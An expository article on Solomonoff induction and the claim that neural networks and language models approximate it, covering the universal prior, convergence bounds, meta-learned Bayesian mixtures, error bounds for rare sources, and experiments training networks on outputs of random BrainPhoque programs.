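# Neural networks and language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction

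## Solomonoff induction and next-token prediction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. Given the beginning of a sequence, it takes every computer program that would have produced that beginning, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Solomonoff set out the idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), where the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. No computer can carry out the method exactly. Large language models also predict the next symbol of a sequence, and several researchers have argued that these models, or the procedure that trains them, approximate Solomonoff induction.

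### Prediction, log loss and regret

A sequence predictor reads a string of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1, and gives each possible next symbol a probability. The probability it gives to a whole string is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive symbol in the string.

The usual score for such a predictor is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. In base 2, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the symbol had probability 1/2, 3 bits if it had probability 1/8, and infinite if it had probability zero. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) that arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. The length of the compressed file in bits equals the predictor's total log loss on the string, give or take a small constant,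 so better prediction gives better compression.

Raw log loss is a poor measure of skill because some sources are noisier than others. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the log loss of a chosen comparison predictor. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a predictor that knows the bias has an average log loss of about 0.88 bits per toss, while one that always gives heads a 50 percent chance has a log loss of exactly 1 bit. The second predictor's regret relative to the first is about 0.12 bits per toss, or about 120 bits over a thousand tosses.

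### The universal prior

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed set of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so it can imitate every other Turing machine. If we fix one universal machine as the reference and write its programs in binary, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, since no program much shorter than the list itself will print them.

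K looks only at the shortest program, whereas the universal prior, M, counts them all. Imagine feeding the reference machine coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance that the first L flips spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^-L, and M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with the string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

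Solomonoff's 2008 paper *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* adds a rule to prevent double counting. The sum includes a program only if removing the program's last bit would stop the machine from printing x. Without this rule, the same program could be counted again with useless bits added to the end.

The probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). This amounts to Bayesian updating. Each program of length L starts with weight 2^-L, and the data eliminate programs whose output doesn't begin with x. The probability of a is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a next.

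Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs print output that begins this way. "Repeat 01" is 6 bits long and prints 0 next. "Print 010101, then only 1s" is 10 bits long and prints 1 next. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/1024, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent. On a real reference machine, infinitely many programs print output that begins with 010101, and the mixture sums over all of them.

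M also covers random sources, because a program can keep reading coin flips as it runs and use them to imitate a biased coin or a noisy grammar. One can therefore also write the universal prior as a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the sum over programs and the universal mixture define exactly the same class of predictors.

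### Dominance and the convergence bound

In the toy case, M(010101) is 16/1024 plus 1/1024, so the mixture's total log loss on the first six symbols is 5.91 bits. If the next symbol is 0, the loss rises by 0.09 bits to 6, the length of "repeat 01". If the next symbol is 1, it rises by 4.09 bits to 10, the length of the other program.

The match occurs because the correct program contributes a term 2^-L to the sum, and the other terms can only add to it. So M(x) is at least 2^-L, and the total log loss is at most L bits, however long the string grows. This property is called dominance. In general, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a component with weight w by at most log2(1/w) bits. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, shows that M's total regret against any Turing machine stays below the length of the program that makes the reference machine imitate that machine,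 regardless of the string's length.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) notes that if a program of N bits generates a binary sequence without any randomness, a predictor that follows M makes fewer than N mistakes over the whole sequence. By dominance, M's total log loss on the sequence is less than N bits. Each mistake adds at least one bit to that loss, because a wrong guess means that M gave the symbol that occurred a probability of at most 1/2.

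For sources with randomness the corresponding result is Solomonoff's convergence bound. Let μ be the true source, and suppose some program can compute its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and μ's for every possible symbol, square the differences and add them up. Average this over the strings that μ might have produced, and sum over all steps, without end. Then

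total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

(Solomonoff's 2008 paper gives half this figure because it counts the error on only one of the two binary symbols.) The left side adds up infinitely many errors and the right side is a fixed number, so the errors must approach zero. If the shortest description of the source takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. An error of 0.1 in predicting a binary symbol adds 0.02 to the sum, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 34,700 in an endless sequence. According to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, dominance is the central ingredient of the proof.

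The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions well and is suddenly asked about linguistics. Its errors would probably increase. The bound still holds, because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers algebra alone, which allows for more total error.

### Normalisation, the reference machine and computability

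M is not quite a probability distribution, because its probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing another symbol, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. If the toy case also had an 8-bit program that printed 010101 and then nothing more, the three weights would be 16, 1 and 4 parts in 1,024. The probability of 0 would be 16/21 and that of 1 would be 1/21, with the remaining 4/21 assigned to neither.

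Solomonoff fixes this by dividing each next-symbol probability by their sum, which brings the toy forecast back to 16/17 and 1/17. The normalised M is never smaller than M, so it keeps M's dominance, as Leike and Hutter point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Grau-Moya and colleagues use the normalised version as the target for neural networks, whose output probabilities always sum to one.

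Everything so far depends on the reference machine because program lengths do, but the dependence is limited. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. If the interpreter is c bits long, every program for the other machine becomes a program for this one that is c bits longer. Switching between two machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, whatever the object, and the same is true of M's total log loss.

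A constant can still be large compared with a short string. On a machine where "repeat 01" takes 12 bits instead of 6, the odds after 010101 become 1 to 4 and the forecast changes to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine, but Young notes that a poor enough machine makes the error bound as large as you like. Solomonoff considered the freedom to choose the machine useful, because researchers can build in what they already know about the subject by giving helpful concepts short codes.

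Finally, no program can compute M, because no general procedure can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print more. M(x) can still be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-L to a running total each time a program of length L finishes printing x. The total only rises, and it converges to M(x), but the remaining gap is never known. Forecasts are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such totals and can move up or down as the computation proceeds. Leike and Hutter prove that M's forecasts cannot be approximated from below, only by guesses that eventually converge. No computable predictor can match M's guarantee either, since for each one there is a computable sequence on which it fails at every step.

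### Transformer language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all large language models use a kind of neural network called a transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a further step transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The standard softmax formula, given in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.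 To write text, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

The model has two limits that M lacks. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once, and tokens before that window don't affect the prediction. Its number of layers is also fixed, which limits the computation it can do for each token. M conditions on the entire past and includes programs no matter how long they take to produce the next symbol.

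Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The weights start random. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the log loss. Developers then train the model further, for instance to hold a conversation.

In-context learning is when a trained model improves at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, will translate the next one. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe this as one learning process inside another. In their account, training changes the weights across many tasks, and the context then serves as the memory in which the model adapts to the current task.

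### The resemblance and three claims

Both M and a language model take a prefix and return probabilities for the next symbol, and log loss can score both. This similarity is weak, since a table of letter frequencies shares it. M differs by giving each program of length L a weight of 2^-L, while the formula for log loss contains no term for program length.

It is also unclear which string to give M for a fair comparison, because Solomonoff induction has no training stage. One option is to give it the whole training corpus followed by the user's prompt, as a single string. Young objects that joining documents adds information that was not in them, such as their order. Another option is to give M only the prompt and treat pretraining as corresponding to the choice of reference machine, a possibility that Young and Witbrock raise in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024).

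People who say that language models approximate Solomonoff induction may mean any of three things, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The most modest claim is that training can bring a network closer to M. Grau-Moya and colleagues run random programs on a universal machine and train networks on the output. They prove that the result would be M in the limit of unlimited data, computing time and network capacity, but call their assumptions about the network unrealistic. The claim is about networks trained on data generated for this purpose, so it could be true even if no commercial language model resembled M.

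Another claim is that language models already behave like M. Young and Witbrock hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. Only tests on actual models can settle this, and they list findings on both sides. If the hypothesis fails, they suggest that transformers may instead be mixtures over simpler machines with limited memory. Dominance would then still hold, but only over the sources those machines can imitate. Genewein and colleagues call large pretrained models among the most practical approximations to date, but say that the gap between them and Solomonoff induction is still large and will never fully close.

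The boldest claim comes from Wan and Mei (2025). In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, they argue that minimising the ordinary pretraining loss approximates the universal prior, and that next-token prediction is therefore approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues accept that a model may learn algorithmic regularities, but argue that training on log loss does not amount to Solomonoff induction, because the loss only fits the model to the probabilities in its data.

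Zenil and colleagues are right on the narrow point about the loss, as a simple case shows. For a network trained only on fair coin tosses, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step. It does so even after a thousand perfect alternations of 0 and 1, when M would assign a probability close to 1 to the next symbol in the pattern. If pretrained models do have some of M's generality, it must come from the text, the architecture or the way training searches for weights.

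## How training on many sources produces a Bayesian mixture

A network trained only on tosses of a fair coin can't use earlier tosses to predict the next one. If the training sequences come from coins with different biases, and the data don't identify the coin, earlier tosses become useful because they carry information about its bias. This difference comes from the data alone, since both networks are trained to minimize log loss. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed that the ideal network for data from many sources makes exactly the forecasts of a Bayesian mixture over those sources.

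### The derivation

In meta-training, a program generates each sequence by picking a source ν with probability w(ν) and sampling from it. The network starts each sequence with an empty memory and predicts it symbol by symbol, without being given the identity of the source. After a batch of sequences, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the total log loss.

Let ν(x) be the probability that source ν generates the sequence x, and let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to x. Then

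expected loss = sum over ν of w(ν) × [sum over x of ν(x) × log2(1/ρ(x))]

The term log2(1/ρ(x)) doesn't depend on ν, because the network can't see which source is at work. Summing over the sources first therefore gives

expected loss = sum over x of ξ(x) × log2(1/ρ(x)), where ξ(x) = sum over ν of w(ν) ν(x)

Here ξ(x) is the overall chance that the loop produces x. It is also a Bayesian mixture of the sources, and the prior weight of each source is how often it turns up in training. The last step is to write log2(1/ρ(x)) as log2(1/ξ(x)) + log2(ξ(x)/ρ(x)), which splits the loss in two:

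expected loss = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ)

The first part, H(ξ), is the entropy of the mixture, the loss that the mixture itself would have. It doesn't depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the mixture ξ to the network ρ, the average extra loss, in bits, of ρ on sequences drawn from ξ. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ, so the loss has a single minimum, at ρ = ξ.

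A predictor that gives every sequence the same probability as ξ also makes the same forecast of each next symbol. After a history h, the ideal network gives symbol a the probability

ξ(a|h) = sum over ν of w(ν|h) × ν(a|h), where w(ν|h) = w(ν) ν(h)/ξ(h)

The factor w(ν|h) is the posterior weight of source ν. It grows if ν predicted the history better than the mixture did and shrinks if ν predicted it worse.

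Ortega and colleagues give Solomonoff's prior as an example. If the sources are the programs of a universal machine and a program of L bits occurs with probability 2^-L, then ξ is the universal prior. The weighting by program length can thus come from the frequencies in the training data, as it does when Grau-Moya and colleagues train on the output of random programs. Ordinary text is not guaranteed to have these frequencies. The derivation shows only that training produces a mixture over whatever produced the text, weighted by how often each source occurs, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that it is hard even to define a "task" for text from the internet.

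### Two coins

Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the other half from one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Before the first toss, the best forecast of heads is 0.5. After one head, the posterior weight of the first coin is 0.9, and the forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two heads, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first coin, and the forecast is about 0.89. After a head and then a tail, the forecast returns to 0.5.

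The network's weights do not change as the history grows. Training has fixed a function from histories to forecasts, and a longer history is a different input to that function. This is usually called amortisation. The network does the heavy computation during training, so it does not need to carry out an explicit Bayesian calculation when it predicts.

After a thousand heads in a row, the ideal network still assigns heads a probability of 0.9, because its Bayesian mixture contains only the two coins. M would assign a probability close to 1.

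Training pushes only weakly towards the right forecasts, because a network can come close to the minimum loss while its forecasts are still visibly off. Over two tosses, the mixture's expected loss is 1.68 bits, and a network that always forecasts 0.5 loses 2 bits. Suppose a network instead picks the likelier coin after the first toss and forecasts as if it were certain of that choice. After a head it forecasts 0.9, where the mixture forecasts 0.82, yet its expected loss is 1.72 bits, only about 0.04 bits more than the mixture's.

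This works only if the network can remember earlier tosses. A network that saw only the position in the sequence would have to forecast 0.5 every time. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) prove that a memoryless model of any size cannot in general converge to the mixture. Their argument also covers stationary models that look back a fixed number of symbols, although they expect the approximation to improve as that number grows.

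### Early tests against exact solutions

To check whether real training reaches the mixture, researchers need sources for which they can compute the mixture exactly. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) used ten prediction tasks of this kind, such as predicting coins and dice with unknown biases. It also used four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory.

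Given the same inputs, the trained networks made almost the same predictions as the exact Bayesian predictor, and training runs that started from different random weights all converged on it. To compare internal states, the researchers trained a second network to translate the LSTM's memory into the exact predictor's state, and the translated states gave nearly the right outputs. Translating the exact predictor's state into the LSTM's memory often worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this is because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For a coin of unknown bias, an exact predictor needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails, but the LSTM may end up with different memories after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

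The match in outputs is more convincing than the match in internal states. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had internal states that matched the exact predictor's fairly well, probably because a large random network retains almost all of its input.

The 2023 experiments by Genewein and colleagues used a harder task. A sequence of 256 tosses could switch to a new coin, with a new unknown bias, at moments hidden from the network. In one version, a switch occurred at the midpoint with probability 1/2, each half could then have a switch at its own midpoint, and so on. The exact mixture averages over all the patterns of switches that this rule allows, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. An algorithm called partition tree weighting computes this average efficiently, so the team could compare the network's predictions with the exact ones.

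Transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks were each trained from ten random initialisations. Under the first rule for the switches, the best runs came close to the exact algorithm, with the simplest recurrent network slightly behind, but some initialisations did worse than others. The later review puts the total gap for this rule at around a hundredth of a bit over 256 tosses. Under a second rule, every network matched the exact mixture almost perfectly on every run.

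The networks had also learned the particular prior in their training data. When tested on sequences whose segment lengths followed a different, uniform distribution, networks trained under the second rule did about as well as the exact algorithm for that rule. Networks trained under the midpoint rule did slightly better than the exact algorithm for theirs, but this advantage was smaller for networks that had matched the algorithm more closely on data like their training data.

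Researchers have also tested sources whose next symbol depends on a variable number of recent symbols. Context-tree weighting (CTW) computes the exact mixture over such sources, and Genewein and colleagues report in their review that large transformers and LSTMs match it too.

All of these tests use mixtures that a fast algorithm can compute exactly, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare the networks with. The tests show that ordinary training can find a non-trivial mixture, but they can't show how far this extends to mixtures that no algorithm computes quickly, or to the universal mixture, which no algorithm computes at all.

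### What the derivation assumes

In their 2026 review, Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang, Orseau and Hutter combine these results into an account of large language models. They describe pretrained models as amortised Bayesian predictors and in-context learning as a consequence of minimising log loss over a rich enough mixture. Whether real language models behave this way is a separate empirical question. The theoretical argument depends on three assumptions.

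The network must be able to represent the mixture. This takes little more than two counters for a coin of unknown bias, but it is impossible for the universal mixture, and a limited context window is an obstacle even for simpler mixtures. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that discarding part of the history leaves a minimum KL divergence that no amount of training can remove.

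Training must also find the right weights. The derivation identifies the minimum of the loss but does not show that gradient descent will reach it. The switching-coin experiments showed a mild form of this problem, with results that varied between initialisations.

Finally, the data must be unlimited, because the expected loss is an average over every sequence the sources could produce. Actual training uses a finite sample.

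If any of these fails, the network's forecast can differ from the mixture's. Genewein and colleagues call this difference the amortisation gap, and they write the network's loss on a source μ as the sum of the entropy of μ, the regret of the ideal predictor M relative to μ, and the KL divergence from M to the network. That sum is correct on average over the prior but can be badly wrong for a single source, because the KL term measures the network's excess loss on sequences drawn from the whole mixture, while the loss on μ depends only on sequences that μ produces.

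### What a near miss costs

Li and Teng work out how much this matters. They consider a network whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most η bits, so that KL(ξ‖ρ) ≤ η. They measure its error by the same sum of squared differences as in Solomonoff's convergence bound. For a source with prior weight w,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is present even for the exact mixture, because it needs evidence to recognise the source. The second term comes from approximating the mixture. If η is 0.01 bits, roughly what the best networks achieved on the switching coins, and the source has weight 2^-20, so that it supplies about one training sequence in a million, then the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

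The division by w arises because training minimizes average loss. If a network loses an extra 10,000 bits on every sequence from a one-in-a-million source, its average loss rises by only about 0.01 bits, so training creates almost no pressure to correct the error.

Li and Teng show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor by constructing a network that fails that badly. Take a source that always prints the same sequence z, and let y be an opening stretch of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q. The network matches the mixture everywhere except after y, where it gives a probability of 50 percent to each of the next N symbols of z. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit to the KL divergence, and training sequences reach it with probability at most q. The total divergence is therefore at most qN, so a limit of η allows N = η/q alterations, rounded down. On the source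 itself, y always occurs, so the network makes all N altered forecasts, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error.

If q is as small as w, the example above gives N = 10,485 and an error of about 5,242. But q can be much larger than w, because many other programs may share the opening y. To rule this out for the universal mixture, Li and Teng use openings made of m ones, a zero and m further bits, chosen so that the whole opening has no description shorter than m bits. The number of ones determines how many bits follow the zero, so no opening of this form is the beginning of another. By a standard coding theorem, q is then at most a constant times 2^-K, where K is the complexity of the source that prints the opening and then zeros forever. There is one such source for every m, so the worst-case error of a network within η of the optimum is of order K + η2^K for infinitely many sources.

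A small average loss allows a network to fail on one source, but the proof constructs each such network for a chosen source and gives no reason to think that gradient descent would produce it. Suwandi shows that computable predictors can fail in this way too. For each target source, a computable predictor reaches the same order of error on suitably long finite sequences.

Suwandi also identifies when the penalty for a rare source applies. A network's shortfall at a history h counts μ(h)/ξ(h) times as much for a user of source μ as it does in training. For the 90-percent coin above, this factor is 1 before the first toss, when nothing yet distinguishes the coins, and 1.98 after two heads, just below its ceiling of 1/w = 2. A source's rarity does no harm until the history reveals which source is at work. For a one-in-a-million source, the factor can then climb to about a million.

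The guarantee is much better when the error is averaged over sources according to the prior. Li and Teng prove that replacing the mixture with the network then adds at most η ln 2 to the squared error, or 0.007 in the example. This is because the mixture's forecast at any history is the posterior-weighted mean of the sources' forecasts. The mean squared distance from those forecasts to any other point is their variance plus the squared distance from the mean to that point. The network's added error is therefore only its squared distance from the mixture's forecast.

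The mixture minimises average error when error is measured by squared error or KL divergence, but not when it is measured by squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. For example, suppose one source prints only 1s and has weight 3/4, and another prints only 0s and has weight 1/4. The mixture gives a probability of 0.75 that the first symbol is a 1, but a probability of 0.9 minimises the average squared Hellinger distance.

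In all these results, η is the excess loss over a whole sequence, so 0.01 bits is a demanding standard. A network that loses an extra 0.01 bits per symbol has η = 10 after 1,000 symbols. The bound for the one-in-a-million source then exceeds 10 million. The squared error over 1,000 symbols can't be more than 2,000 anyway, so at that level of accuracy the theory gives no useful guarantee for rare sources.

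### Rare tasks and added data

People seldom use a model on tasks in the proportions of its training data. Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers the cases in between the average and the single source. Suppose the test draws sources from a new prior w′, and no source is more than C times as likely under w′ as under w. Then the network's average error exceeds that of the best mixture for the new prior by at most

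ln 2 × (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))²

which is of order log C + Cη. With C = 1 this gives back the average result. For a test on one source, C is 1/w, and the formula yields about 7,900 in the running example, against the 5,242 that the constructed failure reaches when q equals w.

The theorem's guarantee for a group of related tasks depends on their combined weight. If 1,024 sources each have weight 2^-20 and the test picks among them evenly, C is 1,024 and the two terms are both about 10. A network may therefore be reliable across a broad family of tasks even though the theorem guarantees very little about any one of them.

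The theorem also quantifies the effect of changing the reference machine. If switching machines changes each source's description length by no more than c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. A 10-bit difference adds about 10 bits to the total log loss of exact Solomonoff induction, but for an approximation it can multiply the effect of η by as much as a million.

Li and Teng argue from this that important but rare tasks should get a larger share of the training data. If a fraction λ of training goes to a chosen family of tasks, the additional error on that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. Giving one percent of training to the one-in-a-million source would reduce the two terms from 20 and 10,500 to about 7 and 1. The same expression applies to the original tasks with 1 − λ in place of λ, so their bound barely changes. Li and Teng also use this reasoning to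 support mixing real-world data with the outputs of random programs.

The calculation assumes that η stays the same after the new data are added. A network with limited capacity may not keep it constant, particularly if the added sequences are hard to predict. The guarantee also covers only tasks that have substantial weight in the synthetic data. This argument alone gives no reason to expect that a large supply of random programs will help with a task that rarely appears among them.

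One could also change the training objective. Li and Teng show that training on the square of each sequence's log loss would replace η/w with its square root, but add a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. An excess of 0.01 under this objective would contribute about 100 for the one-in-a-million source. If the training data have category labels, one could instead minimise the excess loss of the worst category. The labels would be necessary only during training.

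They suggest that the difference between the average and worst case helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks but still fail on unusual tasks. This explanation is plausible but qualitative. Nobody can write down the mixture behind internet text, so nobody can measure η or w for a real model.

### Finite data and longer sequences

With a finite sample, the expected KL divergence can be infinite. In an example from Li and Teng, a learner sees tosses of a fair coin and must choose between two models, "always tails" and "heads with probability 1/4". If every toss in the training set is tails, the learner picks the first model, which incurs infinite loss the first time a head appears. More data make this less likely but never impossible, so the expectation stays infinite. Squared error avoids the problem, because its expected excess is at most the error from limited capacity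 and imperfect training, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences.

The exponential shrinkage in the proof can be extremely slow, because its rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all binary sequences of length 256 can occur, that probability is at most 2^-256, and the bound would need more than 2^500 training sequences to give any guarantee.

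Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, obtain a more informative rate for a narrower problem. Their model sees example pairs of inputs and numerical outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. It is a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. If the model has m internal features and trains on N prompts of p examples each, its average squared distance from the Bayesian forecast is at most of order

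m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of an example and α measures smoothness. More features improve the first term and worsen the second. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, so within this bound longer prompts can't fully make up for having seen too few tasks.

Li and Teng's finite-data analysis assumes that test sequences are as long as the training sequences. It leaves longer ones open, and experiments suggest that this gap is serious. In the 2023 study by Genewein and colleagues, networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses fell steadily further behind the exact algorithm on sequences of up to 4,096, with LSTMs degrading least. The 2026 review describes a sharper failure on the sources that CTW handles. Transformers that had matched CTW at the training length of 256 symbols broke down at 1,024, probably because training had not included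 such positions, while LSTMs declined gradually and CTW was unaffected. A trained network may therefore approximate the Bayesian mixture only up to its training length, while Solomonoff's bound covers an infinite sequence.

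## Training networks on the outputs of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to build a training set whose ideal predictor is M and to test how closely real networks approximate M.

### Sampling from the universal prior

No program can compute M, but researchers can easily sample from it by running a universal machine on coin flips and recording what it prints. They don't need to know how probable any string is.

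The catch is that the procedure may never finish. There are infinitely many programs, some programs run forever, and an output can be endless. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore cap the program length at L bits, the running time at s steps and the output at n symbols. For strings of up to n symbols, this gives a computable version of M:

M_{s,L,n}(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p of at most L bits whose output begins with x within s steps

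Raising a limit can only add programs to the sum, so this quantity rises towards M as all three limits grow. The team proves that the sample frequencies converge to this quantity as the sample grows.

Some programs stop printing before they reach n symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues pad these short strings to length n with arbitrary symbols but leave the padding out of the log loss. In the toy case from the first section, 1,024 samples would include an average of 21 strings beginning with 010101, of which 16 would continue with 0, one would continue with 1 and four would end there. Only the 17 that continue count towards the forecast of the seventh symbol, so the loss is lowest when the network gives 0 a probability of 16/17, which is the forecast of the normalised M.

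Training the network with a special end marker in the gap would instead teach it the unnormalised M, with probability 4/21 on the marker. The team preferred the normalised target partly because using the marker would require distinguishing finished programs from those still running.

### The BrainPhoque machine

For the experiments, the team needed a universal machine on which almost any random input makes a usable program. It adapted Brainfuck, a minimal programming language from 1993, and called the result BrainPhoque.

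BrainPhoque has a working tape of 200 cells. Each cell starts at 0 and can hold any number from 0 to 16, which gives an output alphabet of 17 symbols. There are seven instructions:

- `>` and `<` move a pointer one cell to the right or left.
- `+` and `-` raise or lower the number under the pointer by one, with 0 following 16.
- `.` prints the number under the pointer.
- `[` and `]` enclose a loop. The machine skips the loop if the number under the pointer is 0. Otherwise it runs the contents and returns to the opening bracket.

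A run lasts at most 1,000 steps and prints at most 256 symbols. One of the sampled programs in the appendix is

`+>--.+[.-..]-.`

The machine raises the first cell to 1 and moves to the second. Two subtractions take that cell from 0 to 15, which the machine prints, and an addition takes it to 16. Each pass through the loop then prints the cell's number, lowers it by one and prints the new number twice. The loop ends at 0, and the last two instructions print a 16. The full output is 15, 16, each number from 15 down to 1 three times, 0 twice and a final 16. The program has 14 instructions and prints 50 symbols in 105 steps.

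If each instruction is drawn uniformly from seven options, this program has probability 7^-14, or 39.3 bits. A predictor that gave all 17 symbols equal probability would lose 204 bits on the same output.

BrainPhoque generates its programs as it runs them. It samples a new instruction only when it reaches the end of the program so far, and it ignores unmatched closing brackets. It also delays sampling the contents of a skipped loop. This avoids sampling code that never runs.

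The step limit allows little computation. A program that prints all 256 symbols has fewer than four steps per symbol, including the print instruction. The team also switched off the instruction that reads random bits, so the data essentially cover only deterministic sequences, whereas M also covers sources such as biased coins.

### Choosing better programs without losing universality

Most random programs are uninteresting. Grau-Moya and colleagues count a program as interesting if it has at most 100 instructions after some automatic shortening, prints the full 256 symbols and isn't too repetitive. To measure repetition, they compare each symbol with the one a fixed number of places earlier, using the spacing that gives the most matches. A sequence is too repetitive if the matches exceed 70 percent of its length. Only 0.02 percent of uniformly sampled programs meet all three criteria. The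 program above doesn't, because it prints only 50 symbols.

Their Theorem 9 shows that the sampling doesn't have to be uniform. Let Q be a computable probability distribution over endless inputs, and let Q(q) be the probability that an input begins with q. Suppose that Q(q) is above zero for every finite q, and that along any endless input the probability of its first n symbols tends to zero as n grows. Then

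M^Q(x) = the sum of Q(q) over all programs q whose output begins with x

is exactly the universal prior of some other universal machine.

The proof constructs that other machine using arithmetic decoding, the reverse of the compression method described in the first section. Arithmetic decoding can turn fair coin flips into inputs distributed according to Q, so the new machine decodes its coin flips and runs the original machine on the result. The first condition ensures that every program can occur as an input. The second ensures that the randomness does not run out, as it would if Q gave positive probability to a single infinite input.

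Q must also be a full probability distribution, with no probability missing. Weighting programs by 4^-L violates this condition. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, the probability M assigns to the symbol that occurs next tends to 1/2, but the probability assigned using these weights falls below 1/3 infinitely often.

The theorem matters in practice because it lets researchers favour useful programs. The team fitted a simple model to the interesting programs. In this model, the probability of each instruction depends on the previous two. Its programs use the print instruction about twice as often as those from the uniform sampler, and they almost never follow `+` with `-`, which would undo it. About 2.5 percent of them are interesting, which the team reports is 137 times the original yield.

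For the 14-instruction program, the published probabilities multiply to about 2^-34, compared with 2^-39 under uniform sampling, so the new sampler would produce it roughly 40 times as often. In the terms of Theorem 9, the program's code length is about 34 bits on the new reference machine, down from 39 on the old one.

However, the theorem applies to the full mixture. With the limits on time and length, neither sampler gives a universal prior, because some computable sequences get zero weight. The networks in the published results were also not trained on data from the improved sampler. The team had not finished retraining them, but expected the results to improve or at least not get worse.

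### The networks

The experiments compared five architectures. Besides the transformer and the LSTM, the team used a simpler recurrent neural network (RNN) and two versions of it with an external memory, arranged as a stack (Stack-RNN) or a tape (Tape-RNN). Each came in three sizes, with these numbers of adjustable weights:

| Architecture | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RNN | 898 | 7,554 | 182,274 |
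| Stack-RNN | 1,147 | 8,532 | 188,061 |
| Tape-RNN | 6,717 | 21,592 | 224,931 |
| LSTM | 2,466 | 19,970 | 477,954 |
| Transformer | 6,498 | 199,170 | 4,733,442 |

The large transformer has about ten times as many weights as the large LSTM, so better results from the transformer can't be credited to its design alone. The team says it intended the sizes for comparing models of the same architecture, because parameter counts are a poor way to compare different architectures.

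Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences of 256 symbols, or 64 million sequences in total. The team trained every architecture and size from three random starting points. If all 64 million sequences were new, about 12,800 would have counted as interesting under the team's filter. With the improved sampler, about 1.6 million would have.

Even 64 million sequences cover very few programs. There are about 40 million possible openings of nine instructions, so each would appear once or twice. The exact 14-instruction program above would appear in about one training run in 10,000. A network therefore can't learn the weights of most programs from repeated examples. It has to generalise from programs that share parts or behaviour, and how it does so depends on its architecture and training algorithm. The convergence proofs don't cover how networks generalise.

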